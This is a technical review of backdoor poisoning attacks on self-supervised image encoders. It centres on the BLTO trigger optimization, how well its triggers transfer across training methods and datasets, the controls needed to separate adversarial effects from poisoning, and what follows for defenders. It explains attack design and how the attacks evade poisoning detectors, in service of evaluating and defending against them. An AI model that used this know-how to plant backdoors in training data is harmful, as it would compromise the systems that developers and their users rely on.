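# Transfer of optimized backdoor triggers across self-supervised methods, architectures and datasets

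## How a self-supervised encoder is backdoored with a trigger tuned on a surrogate

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that other programs can use. In self-supervised learning, developers train the encoder on unlabeled images, often gathered from the web. Someone then freezes the encoder and trains a small downstream classifier on its feature vectors, using a modest set of labeled examples. Self-supervised learning is attractive because training the encoder requires no annotators, but this also means that hardly anyone looks at the images. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, observed that inspecting such a dataset by hand would cost about as much as labeling it.

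In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, meaning a patch or a faint pattern, to a small share of the images on which the victim will train an encoder. The classifier built on that encoder handles ordinary images well, but it assigns most images with the trigger to a class the attacker chose, such as "truck". The attacker never sees the victim's training and cannot test the trigger on the victim's encoder. One option is to train a stand-in encoder, called the surrogate, and tune the trigger until it works there, in the hope that it will also work on the victim. A trigger transfers if the attacker fixed it before the victim's training began and it works on a victim that differs from the surrogate. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BLTO (Bi-Level Trigger Optimization), the attack that supplies most of the evidence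 on transfer.

### Training an encoder on two views of each image

The training methods SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam recur in this literature. Each one randomly alters an image twice and trains the encoder to give the two altered versions, called views, similar feature vectors. The alterations, called augmentations, include cropping the image and resizing the crop to full size, shifting the colors, and blurring. For example, one crop of a photo might show a truck's cab and another its rear wheels. An encoder that gives both crops similar vectors has to pick up something about trucks that is recognizable in either one.

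The choice of augmentations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, found that cropping alone gives poor features. They suspected that because crops of one photo share a color distribution, the network can match them by color and learn little else. Randomly changing the colors of the crops prevents this matching by color.

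An encoder that gave every image the same vector would achieve perfect agreement between views but be useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and the four methods differ mainly in how they prevent it.

SimCLR, the method of that 2020 paper, uses negative examples, which are views of other images. A batch of N images yields 2N views. Each view i has one partner j and 2(N − 1) negatives, and the loss for the pair is

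$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z is the encoder's output after it passes through a small extra network, which developers discard after training. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar outputs from dissimilar ones. Minimizing the loss pulls partners' outputs together and pushes other outputs away from them. SimCLR benefits from large batches because they supply more negatives for each pair, such as 16,382 in a batch of 8,192 images.

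*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) described MoCo, which takes its negatives from a queue of earlier batches, so their number no longer depends on the batch size. A second encoder, a momentum copy of the first, produces the queued vectors. At each step, its weights become a weighted average of their old values (99.9% by default) and the weights of the encoder in training. Because the second encoder changes slowly, old and new entries in the queue remain comparable.

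BYOL (*Bootstrap Your Own Latent*; Grill, Strub et al., 2020) trains without negatives. It gives one view to an "online" network and the other to a momentum copy of that network. A small added network, the predictor, learns to predict the copy's output from the online network's output. Gradients update only the online network and the predictor.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, then dropped the momentum copy as well. Their method, SimSiam, passes both views through a single encoder, applies a predictor to one side, and puts a stop-gradient on the other so that its output is treated as a constant. When they removed the stop-gradient, accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 object classes, fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is chance. They could not explain why the stop-gradient works. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022)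 later traced its effect to a part of the gradient that pushes feature vectors away from their common center.

| Method | Negative examples | Network for the second view | Guard against collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Other images in the batch | Same encoder | Repulsion from negatives |
| MoCo | Queue of earlier images | Momentum copy | Repulsion from negatives |
| BYOL | None | Momentum copy | Predictor and slow-moving target |
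| SimSiam | None | Same encoder | Stop-gradient and predictor |

Papers on backdoors usually call all of these methods "contrastive". Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, use the word for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, apply it to all four (MoCo in its second version), while noting that BYOL and SimSiam need no negative pairs. Grill and colleagues had distinguished BYOL from contrastive methods for that reason. The difference matters when reading transfer results, because a trigger tuned on SimSiam and tested on SimCLR moves from a loss without negative pairs to one that depends on them.

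### Alignment and uniformity

Much of the argument about why triggers succeed or fail uses two terms from Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. They consider encoders f that scale every feature vector to length one, so that each image becomes a point on a sphere. Alignment means that two views of one image land close together. Uniformity means that the images as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Each property has its own loss, and a lower value means more of the property:

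$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2}$$

On the left, x and y are two views of the same image, and on the right they are two independent random images. The constants α and t are positive. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives approaches infinity, the contrastive loss splits into two terms. Perfect alignment minimizes one, and perfect uniformity, if an encoder can achieve it, minimizes the other. No encoder can achieve both on a finite set of images, so training results in a compromise between them.

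The proof covers losses with negatives, such as those of SimCLR and MoCo. It does not extend to SimSiam, where Sun and colleagues apply the same terms and treat the stop-gradient as the uniformity mechanism. Their analogy is reasonable, since a collapsed encoder is as far from uniform as possible, but an encoder can avoid collapse without spreading images evenly.

### How a trigger gets tied to a class without labels

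Suppose the target class is "truck". The attacker collects some truck photos, adds the trigger to each and gets them into the victim's training data. The attacker has to know that the photos show trucks, but the victim's training uses no labels. Each poisoned photo contains both a truck and the trigger, and alignment pulls its two views toward each other.

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let the features of a poisoned image be a mixture, (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(r), of the features of the clean truck x and those of the trigger r. Multiplying out the similarity between two views of that image gives one term that aligns the truck with itself, one that aligns the trigger with itself, and a cross term:

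$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(f(x)^{\top}f(r^{+}) + f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})\right)$$

The plus sign marks the second view. Training that raises the total similarity also tends to raise the cross term, which moves the trigger's features toward those of trucks. Feature mixing in real encoders is only approximately linear, so the derivation is closer to an intuition than a proof.

Labels are first used after the encoder is trained, when the downstream developer fits a classifier to clean, correctly labeled photos. The classifier learns to label a region of feature space "truck". The encoder maps a photo of a cat with the trigger into that region, so the classifier labels it a truck.

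Two attacks that use this mechanism with a fixed trigger are the usual comparisons for BLTO. SSL-Backdoor, from Saha and colleagues, pastes a small colored square at a random spot on target-class images. CTRL, from Li and colleagues, strengthens chosen frequencies in an image's color channels, adding a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. At test time, the attacker can apply this pattern more strongly than in the training data.

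Researchers disagree about how the two views contribute to the backdoor. A common explanation is that random crops sometimes leave the trigger in one view and the truck in the other, and training then teaches the encoder to match them. Saha and colleagues tested this with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by putting the trigger in only one view. Averaged over ten pairings of trigger and target class, this produced 52 false positives for the target class on 5,000 triggered validation images, compared with 461 for the ordinary attack and 23 for a clean encoder. They concluded that when both views contain the rigid patch, the encoder learns it as an easy feature to match, and then associates it with the class it always accompanies.

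The test is not decisive, because the view with the trigger could still show part of the target object. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, composed images so that separate crops tend to capture the trigger and the target object, and their attack works well. Both routes seem possible, depending on how the attacker builds the poisoned images.

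The broader claim that encoders learn the trigger through view matching has better support. Saha and colleagues also attacked encoders trained with two older methods that do not pull views together, Jigsaw (put shuffled image pieces in order) and RotNet (name the angle of rotation). Triggered images gave only about 58 false positives with Jigsaw, against 47 on a clean encoder, and about 63 with RotNet, against 49. Both encoders were also far less accurate to begin with, which somewhat weakens the comparison with view-matching methods.

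Augmentation can remove the trigger before the encoder learns it. When Li and colleagues moved SSL-Backdoor's patch from random positions to the lower-right corner, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.5%, about chance, on a SimCLR victim trained on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so it survives cropping, but blur removes it. With a SimSiam victim on ImageNet-100, Sun and colleagues found that adding Gaussian blur to the victim's augmentations cut CTRL's success rate from 35.62% to 1.04%.

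The other obstacle is uniformity, which pushes different images apart. Hundreds of different poisoned photos with an identical trigger resemble one another in a way that the loss penalizes, so training favors encoders that give the trigger less weight. Sun and colleagues tracked both losses on triggered images while a SimCLR victim trained. BLTO's images showed lower alignment loss and higher uniformity loss than those of SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, which they interpreted as resistance to uniformity. That interpretation is plausible, but the measurement is close to a restatement of the attack's success, because triggered images that all land in the truck region are bunched together, and bunching raises uniformity loss.

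### Poisoning the data and tampering with the training

Dai and colleagues divide attacks on these encoders into two groups. In data-only poisoning, the attacker can only add images to the training set. In encoder-controlled attacks, the attacker changes the encoder or its training directly. In BadEncoder, for example, the attacker optimizes an encoder's weights so that it responds to the trigger, then gives the encoder to others. The Noisy Alignment paper treats attacks with control over training as an upper bound on what poisoned data alone can achieve.

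Transfer from a surrogate is a problem for an attacker who controls only the training data, because an attacker who trains and ships the encoder can check the backdoor before release. A high success rate for an attacker who controls the encoder's training is therefore no evidence about an encoder that someone else will train from scratch.

BLTO is a data-only attack. In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker doesn't know the victim's method, architecture, hyperparameters or training distribution, but controls a small part of the training data and has a set of reference images from the target class. The default experiment is easier for the attacker, because the victim uses the same method and architecture as the surrogate and the attacker tunes the trigger on the victim's training dataset. Only the tests that change one of these conditions are evidence about transfer.

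### BLTO's two-level objective

BLTO replaces the fixed pattern with a generator, a neural network that takes an image and returns it slightly changed. The change depends on the image, so two triggered images need not carry the same pattern. Sun and colleagues tune the generator by solving one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t_1,\,t_2}\Big[S\big(f_{\theta}(t_1(g_{\psi}(x))),\, f_{\theta}(t_2(x_r))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta)$$

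The right-hand part, the inner level, trains the surrogate encoder f, with weights θ, on a poisoned dataset D_b using the ordinary self-supervised loss. D_b contains clean images plus reference images to which the current generator g, with weights ψ, has added the trigger. The left-hand part, the outer level, adds the trigger to any clean image x, applies a random augmentation t₁, and compares the resulting features with those of an augmented clean reference image x_r from the target class. It then updates the generator's weights to increase the similarity S between the two sets of features.

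The algorithm trains the surrogate for some steps on poisoned data, updates the generator for some steps while holding the surrogate fixed, makes new poisoned data with the updated generator, and repeats. It alternates this way because solving the inner level exactly would require training a complete encoder after every small change to the generator. It occasionally restarts the surrogate from fresh weights, which keeps the search from settling on a poor local solution.

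Tuning the trigger this way exposes it to the two things that weaken fixed triggers. The outer objective applies augmentations to the triggered image, and the surrogate method's way of preventing collapse affects the trigger through θ. Sun and colleagues measured each level's contribution by removing it. With a SimSiam victim on CIFAR-10, the full procedure reached a success rate of 84.63%, compared with 17.44% without the inner level and 12.01% without the outer level. Simulating the poisoned training therefore accounts for most of the effect when victim and surrogate use the same method.

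The formula has no term for the victim, and the weights θ are always the surrogate's. It is therefore a hypothesis that a trigger that survives the surrogate's training will also survive other training. Sun and colleagues support this hypothesis with high success rates on several other methods and architectures.

### Default test conditions and measurements

Unless they state otherwise, Sun and colleagues train the surrogate with SimSiam and poison 1% of the victim's training images. They bound the trigger at 8/255, so it changes each of a pixel's color values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The encoders are ResNets, standard convolutional networks whose names include their number of layers. Each dataset has a single target class.

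| Dataset | Surrogate encoder | Target class | Poisoned images | Share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | truck | 500 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | apple | 500 | All |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | nautilus | 1,300 | Practically all |

The last column follows from the size of the classes. In a dataset of 100 equal classes, 1% of the images is an entire class, so every apple image in the CIFAR-100 victim's training data carries a trigger. Saha and colleagues also poisoned a full ImageNet-100 class in one of their tests, and described that case as an estimate of the upper bound on their attack's success. An attacker who plants pictures on the web would rarely control every image of an object.

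Another limitation is that BLTO was tested on only one target class per dataset. In the ten pairings that Saha and colleagues ran against BYOL, with the same kind of patch and the same poisoning rate, false positives ranged from 289 for "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 for "gas mask". BLTO's results may vary less, but confirming that would require testing more classes.

Two further defaults affect comparisons. Sun and colleagues tune the trigger with augmentations that include Gaussian blur, but the default victim's augmentations do not. Their downstream classifier is normally a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives an image the label of the images closest to it in feature space, drawn from the full clean, labeled training set. Other groups often train a linear layer instead.

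The tests report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered test images that the downstream classifier assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Sun and colleagues call clean accuracy "backdoor accuracy" when the encoder is poisoned, which is easy to misread. A successful backdoor leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged, so a routine check won't reveal it. In the default CIFAR-10 test, clean accuracy was 90.18% with poisoning and 91.24% without.

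The right baseline for ASR is the rate for an attack that has no effect, which is above zero. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in ten classes, so a classifier unaffected by the trigger still labels about a tenth of them "truck", giving an ASR of about 10%. With 100 classes the figure is about 1%. The unpoisoned encoders of Sun and colleagues match this, at 9.97% to 10.37% on CIFAR-10 and 0.89% to 1.12% on the two datasets with more classes.

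Those figures also suggest that the count includes images that belong to the target class. If the testers had left the trucks out, a classifier with 90% accuracy would label only about 1% of the remaining images as trucks. Including the trucks hardly changes an ASR above 90%, but it noticeably inflates the ASR of a weak attack. SSL-Backdoor's 20.81% against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 falls to about 12% when only non-truck images are counted, assuming that every truck was still classified as a truck. The 10% baseline also holds only if the trigger doesn't push images toward the target class in an encoder that never saw a poisoned image, which is doubtful for a trigger optimized to resemble that class.

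## Checking that a reported success rate measures backdoor transfer

An attack can score above 90% against several self-supervised methods without any backdoor transfer. The attacker may have tuned a new trigger for each encoder, in which case nothing carried over from one to the next. Or the trigger may work even on encoders trained without poisoned images, in which case the trigger transfers but its success doesn't depend on a backdoor. An assessor should rule out both explanations before comparing success rates.

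### When the attacker fixed the trigger

If the attacker optimizes the trigger again for each new victim, the test shows how widely the optimization procedure works. This can be useful, but it does not help predict what happens to an encoder that the attacker cannot access.

INACTIVE's results look better than BLTO's. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average ASR of 99.09% for it, and tests it on five datasets and six training frameworks: SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam, SwAV (which sorts images into clusters) and CLIP (which learns from images with captions). However, the attacker starts with a clean encoder that has already been trained, knows the method and augmentations that produced it, and modifies it. One part of the loss pulls the modified encoder's features for triggered images toward those of target-class images.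 Another moves the trigger's color changes away from those the augmentations make, and a third keeps the trigger hard to see.

The part about color depends on knowing the victim's augmentation recipe. Suppose an encoder gives an image and every augmented version of it the same feature vector. If the trigger is one of those augmentations, triggered and untriggered images also get the same vector, and no downstream classifier can tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the idealized encoder and conclude that a trigger should differ clearly from the augmentations. An attacker who has not seen the recipe would have to guess it, but that might be easy because most recipes include color jitter and random grayscale.

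The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) presents tests on MoCo, BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV under the heading of generalization to other frameworks. In each test, the attacker modifies an encoder pretrained with that method. High scores on all four would show that the optimization succeeds each time, but not that a trigger made for a SimCLR encoder works on someone else's BYOL encoder.

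By the same test, the success rates in *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) are not evidence of transfer to an unseen victim. *DSBA* describes its attack as a "collaborative optimization" with an inner and an outer level, which resembles the description of BLTO. But BLTO's attacker never releases the surrogate, while DSBA's attacker supplies customers with the same encoder that was trained alongside the trigger generator. Wang and colleagues state that the attack applies only when customers take a pretrained encoder from an untrusted source. BadVision, a 2025 attack on the vision encoders inside models that answer questions about images, also alters the encoder itself, so its success rates are not evidence of such transfer either.

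The INACTIVE and DSBA papers both cite BLTO's 84.63% against SimSiam as a sign that poisoning attacks are too weak. This compares attacks that control the encoder with one that only poisons data. Zhang and colleagues also say that attacks like theirs have better "transferability". They appear to mean that the backdoor still works when the downstream dataset differs from the pretraining dataset, which is different from transfer to an encoder trained in another way.

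A less obvious form of retuning is to try several triggers on the victim and report the best one, which uses information that a real attacker lacks. Reporting the success rate from the best point in the victim's training has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Noisy Alignment, reran an attack called CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100. With MoCo v2 and BYOL victims, its success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and often fell after that. Reporting the peak would assume that the attacker controls when the victim stops training. Chen and colleagues report results at the end of training unless they state otherwise.

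BLTO's main tests on SimCLR and BYOL pass this check because Sun and colleagues tuned one generator on a SimSiam surrogate, then trained those encoders on data poisoned with it. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL pass trivially because their triggers are not tuned to any encoder.

### Triggers that need no poisoning

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed using a trained network, that causes the network to produce the wrong output. It exploits features the network already responds to, so the attacker needs no access to the training data. Such perturbations often work on other networks too, because networks trained on similar images rely on similar features. If a perturbation adds faint truck-like features to a photo of a cat, even an encoder trained only on clean images may give the photo a representation close to those of trucks.

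BLTO's trigger could plausibly work in this way. The outer level of its optimization is the same as making a targeted adversarial perturbation, except that the surrogate has already trained on triggered images. The similarity score rises if the surrogate has learned to associate the trigger with trucks or if the trigger simply produces truck-like features in it, and the objective doesn't separate these two effects.

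The generator's origin also suggests that its triggers might work without poisoning. Sun and colleagues took its architecture from the public code for TTP, a method for making targeted adversarial perturbations that transfer to unseen models. That architecture was designed for attacks without poisoning, although an architecture does not determine what a generator learns. Sun and colleagues also attribute the trigger's success partly to its content. They describe tentacle-like patterns in a trigger whose target class is "nautilus", and argue that the similarity between trigger and target tightens the cluster of poisoned and target-class images.

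Some researchers have tried to prevent this effect. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, study a backdoor in ordinary labeled-data classifiers that the attacker can later remove. The attacker asks the model's provider to delete some of the poisoned images, and the provider adjusts the model to forget them. A trigger that acted as an adversarial perturbation would spoil the plan, because it would keep working after the deletion. They therefore add a penalty to the trigger's objective:

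$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{non-adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_{\text{clean}}}(G(x)),\,y\big)$$

Here G(x) is the image with its trigger, y is its correct label, and θ_clean are the weights of the classifier f trained without poison. The loss is large when this clean classifier mislabels triggered images. BLTO's objective does not include this loss. An attack whose objective does include it still needs testing on clean versions of the victim, because the attacker can compute the loss only on models they have.

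The necessary control is an encoder trained with the victim's recipe on the victim's data, with the poisoned images replaced by their originals. The tester builds the same kind of downstream classifier on it and shows it the same triggered test images. The share that it assigns to the target class is the clean-encoder rate. The trigger has to appear at its test-time strength. Three measurements then separate the sources of success:

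| Encoder | Test images | What the share assigned to the target class measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Without trigger | Chance level |
| Clean | With trigger | Clean-encoder rate: chance plus any adversarial effect |
| Poisoned | With trigger | ASR: all of the above plus the effect of poisoning |

Testing the poisoned encoder on images without the trigger is also useful, since poisoning might make it favor the target class in general. A large bias of this kind usually shows up in clean accuracy. The control requires one additional training run, or a few to measure how much the rate varies between runs.

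### The clean-encoder rates implied by the Noisy Alignment paper

Chen and colleagues ran this control on BLTO. They report that its triggered images carry such strong features of the target class that 80% to 90% of them are classified as that class "even without backdoor training". They therefore include a second row of BLTO results, normalized by the success rate on an uninfected model. The 80% to 90% range can only refer to CIFAR-10, since BLTO's success rate in their ImageNet-100 tests never exceeded 77.6% even with poisoning.

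The paper does not give the formula, but the CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with subtracting the clean-encoder rate from the measured ASR. For MoCo v2, the measured ASR is 99.1% and the normalized value is 13.1%, so the clean-encoder rate should be 86.0%, which is within the stated range. The differences for the other three methods are 90.3%, 81.4% and 83.1%, which also match the range to within rounding.

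| Dataset | Victim's method | Measured ASR | Normalized ASR | Clean-encoder rate implied by subtraction | Share of the remaining gap closed by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 86.0% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 9.1% | 90.3% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 17.7% | 81.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 15.6% | 83.1% | 92% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 34.0% | 11.1% | 38% |
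| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 47.1% | 30.5% | 68% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 23.1% | 8.5% | 25% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 41% |

The first two columns of percentages are Chen and colleagues' own, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues may instead have divided the difference by the measured ASR, which would give the share of successes that depends on poisoning. This formula fits the CIFAR-10 figures almost as well, because dividing by an ASR close to 100% changes little, so those figures can't be used to tell which formula they used. On ImageNet-100, division would imply clean-encoder rates of about 24% to 41%, compared with 8.5% to 30.5% under subtraction. Subtraction is the simpler reading, but the ImageNet-100 rates in the table are less certain than those for CIFAR-10.

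Under either formula, the clean-encoder rates are far above chance. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' appendix lists success rates of 8% to 9% on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, apparently for their own trigger, a colored patch. If so, their clean encoders do not simply favor the target class, and the high rates come from BLTO's trigger.

### Why subtraction understates the backdoor on CIFAR-10

In the normalized row, poisoning adds 13.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 34.0 points on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2, but the largest possible gain also differs between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, 86.0% of triggered images already succeed on a clean encoder, so poisoning can add at most 14.0 points. On ImageNet-100 it could add up to 88.9 points. The smaller gain on CIFAR-10 therefore does not show that the backdoor is weaker there.

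One way to allow for the ceiling is to measure how much of the available gap poisoning closes. If A is the ASR and c is the clean-encoder rate, both as percentages, then

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{A-c}{100-c}$$

For MoCo v2, this gives 13.1/14.0, or about 94%, on CIFAR-10 and 34.0/88.9, or about 38%, on ImageNet-100. By this measure, poisoning is much more effective on CIFAR-10. Another advantage of the measure is that it stays the same whether or not the testers count images from the target class, as long as both encoders still recognize all of them. Counting them shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

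The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Noisy Alignment's ASR on CIFAR-10 is 75.9% with MoCo v2, 72.6% with BYOL and 79.9% with SimSiam. If the 8% to 9% in the appendix is its clean-encoder rate, subtracting that rate leaves 65 to 71 points, far more than BLTO's 9 to 18. On the same assumption, however, Noisy Alignment closes only about 70% to 78% of the gap between its clean-encoder rate and 100%, while BLTO closes 94% or 95% with the same three methods. Chen and colleagues normalize only BLTO's results, and only by subtraction, which favors their own attack. Still, a reader who wants to know how many additional images poisoning affects would also subtract the clean-encoder rate.

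The gap measure is also biased, but in BLTO's favor. An image counts as a success when its features cross the classifier's boundary, however far they had to move. The trigger alone may have brought most of the remaining 14% of images close to that boundary, so a weak backdoor could move them across. Closing 94% of a small gap may therefore take a weaker backdoor than closing 38% of a large one. Success rates near 100% don't measure how strong the backdoor is, whichever correction the assessor applies.

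A continuous measurement would be more informative. Sun and colleagues already use one to follow the attack during training. They average the features of all triggered images to get a center C_trig, do the same for each class k to get C_k, and compute

$$S_N = \frac{S(C_{\text{trig}},\,C_{\text{target}})}{\text{average over } k \text{ of } S(C_{\text{trig}},\,C_k)}$$

where S is a similarity score. A high value means that triggered images lie closer to the target class than to classes in general. Comparing S_N between a clean and a poisoned encoder would show a difference even if nearly every triggered image succeeded on both. Testing both encoders with weakened triggers would also help, because at some strength the clean-encoder rate should fall to near chance and leave room for the effect of poisoning to appear.

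### The conflicting result in the BLTO paper

Sun and colleagues report success rates of about 10% on CIFAR-10 for encoders trained without poison. If they obtained these figures with BLTO's trigger at its usual strength, the trigger has no adversarial effect on their encoders, and Chen and colleagues' objection does not apply to their results. Measured against Sun and colleagues' baseline, poisoning adds between 75 and 84 percentage points to BLTO's success rate on the three main methods. If the clean-encoder rates from the Noisy Alignment paper held for the same encoders, poisoning would add only 3 to 8 points.

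The BLTO paper defines ASR as a rate on triggered images. Taken literally, this means the unpoisoned encoders were tested with a trigger, but the paper does not specify which trigger or what strength. A single "non backdoor" row serves as the reference for SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO, whose triggers are quite different, so it cannot be a proper control for all three. Ordinary test images without a trigger would also give these results, so the row cannot show whether a trigger was used.

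One table in the paper's appendix probably contains a printing error. It lists an ASR of 90.88% for a MoCo encoder that had no backdoor, which would confirm the high clean-encoder rate. Its numbers appear to have been swapped with those in the neighboring table, which is supposed to show how BLTO's success against SimCLR varies with the temperature in SimCLR's loss. The supposed MoCo table includes a clean accuracy of 90.10% and an ASR of 91.27%, which is exactly BLTO's default result against SimCLR and belongs in the temperature table. With the numbers swapped back, the unpoisoned MoCo encoder has an ASR of 10.18%, in line with the other methods, so the 90.88% is not reliable support for Chen and colleagues.

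Other experiments in the BLTO paper offer mixed, indirect evidence. The strongest support for the adversarial explanation comes from distillation, a defense in which a new encoder learns to reproduce the poisoned encoder's outputs on clean images. The new encoder is never trained on images containing the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn a response to something like a colored patch. Chen and colleagues found that distillation reduced Noisy Alignment's ASR to below 1%. When Sun and colleagues distilled an encoder poisoned with BLTO, using the clean CIFAR-10 training set, the ASR fell only from 90.33% to 81.08%. A trigger that succeeds 80% to 90% of the time on any encoder would produce roughly this result. The test is not conclusive, because BLTO's backdoor may rely on features that also occur in clean images, and the new encoder could learn those through distillation.

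Sun and colleagues found that BLTO's success against a BYOL encoder on CIFAR-10 increased with the poisoning rate, which is evidence of a backdoor. Its success also increased with trigger strength, but the same would be true of an adversarial perturbation. How much of the total success the backdoor explains depends on the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, where the poisoning rate is zero.

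Two more results suggest that resembling the target class is not always enough for a trigger to fool an encoder. BLTO without its inner level, which is closer to an ordinary adversarial generator, reached 71.98% against SimCLR and 60.13% against BYOL but did poorly against SimSiam, even with poisoning. Narcissus, an attack from supervised learning, puts target-class content into its trigger. At four times BLTO's maximum pixel change, it reached 73.01% against SimCLR, 58.64% against BYOL and 3.48% against SimSiam. Neither attack uses the full BLTO trigger, so these results don't show how that trigger behaves on a clean encoder.

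Both papers may be right about their own experiments. Chen and colleagues do not state how strong they made BLTO's trigger, and a larger perturbation would raise the clean-encoder rate. The two groups' encoders also differ in training and accuracy, and Chen and colleagues use a linear downstream classifier, while Sun and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor rule. Any of these differences could affect how easily the trigger fools a clean encoder.

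On balance, the Noisy Alignment paper is more persuasive on this point because it explicitly describes a test of BLTO's images on clean encoders. However, the result comes from one group, which published it alongside a competing attack. Applying BLTO's generator to several clean encoders at the standard limit of 8/255 would largely settle the dispute. Until someone publishes that test, it is safest to treat BLTO's CIFAR-10 results on other methods and architectures as upper limits on backdoor transfer. They show that the trigger works on encoders other than the surrogate, but not how much of its success depends on poisoning.

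### What the distinction means for a defender

The usual response to data poisoning is to find and remove the poisoned images. If a trigger also works as an adversarial perturbation, this removes only the risk that came from training. Under the subtraction reading, a perfect filter would reduce BLTO's success against MoCo v2 from 99.1% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 45.1% to 11.1% on ImageNet-100. Filtering would therefore be well worth the effort on ImageNet-100 but accomplish little on CIFAR-10.

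This also affects how defenders should interpret tests of detection tools. Sun and colleagues tried ASSET, a tool for separating poisoned training images from clean ones, on their CIFAR-10 data. It caught only 5.39% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 32.17% of the clean ones, but even perfect detection might not have made the encoder safe. They also ran Neural Cleanse and SSL-Cleanse, which look for signs of a backdoor in a trained model. The scores were 1.34 and 1.56, below the alarm threshold of 2, and they concluded that the attack evades detection. But if most of the attack's success comes from an ordinary adversarial weakness, there may be less of a backdoor for these tools to find.

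Defenses that make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input should help whether or not the weakness came from poisoning. In Sun and colleagues' tests, I-BAU, which they describe as adversarial training, was the most effective mitigation. It lowered the ASR from 90.33% to 56.87% and clean accuracy from 90.97% to 80.26%. CLP, which prunes suspicious neurons, left the ASR at 87.57%. This pattern is consistent with the ASR having an adversarial component, though a backdoor with a faint trigger might respond the same way.

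Backdoors and adversarial perturbations also threaten different sets of systems. A backdoor affects only encoders trained on the attacker's images, so a developer who can vouch for the source of every training image has good protection. An adversarial perturbation threatens any encoder that responds to the same features, including one trained entirely on trusted data. Both attacks require altering the images that the deployed system receives, but an adversarial perturbation doesn't require getting poisoned images into a training set.

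## When the victim uses a different self-supervised method

An attacker who tunes a trigger on SimSiam cannot know whether the victim will train with SimSiam, SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo. Sun and colleagues tested how much this matters in two experiments. In one, the surrogate always used SimSiam and only the victim's method changed. In the other, they changed the surrogate's method as well. On average, the trigger did about as well on other methods as on the one used to tune it, although the tests cover few conditions. The figures are raw success rates, so they include whatever success BLTO's trigger would have on a clean encoder, and how much that would be is disputed.

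### A SimSiam trigger on SimCLR and BYOL victims

The first experiment covers three datasets. For BLTO, only the SimCLR and BYOL columns are evidence about transfer. The fixed triggers of CTRL and SSL-Backdoor are included for comparison.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 32.18% | 23.88% | 34.76% |
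| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 20.81% | 17.04% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90.38% | 92.13% | 86.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 53.49% | 85.67% | 64.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 33.61% | 41.58% | 10.17% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96.45% | 99.82% | 98.58% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 46.58% | 43.16% | 35.62% |
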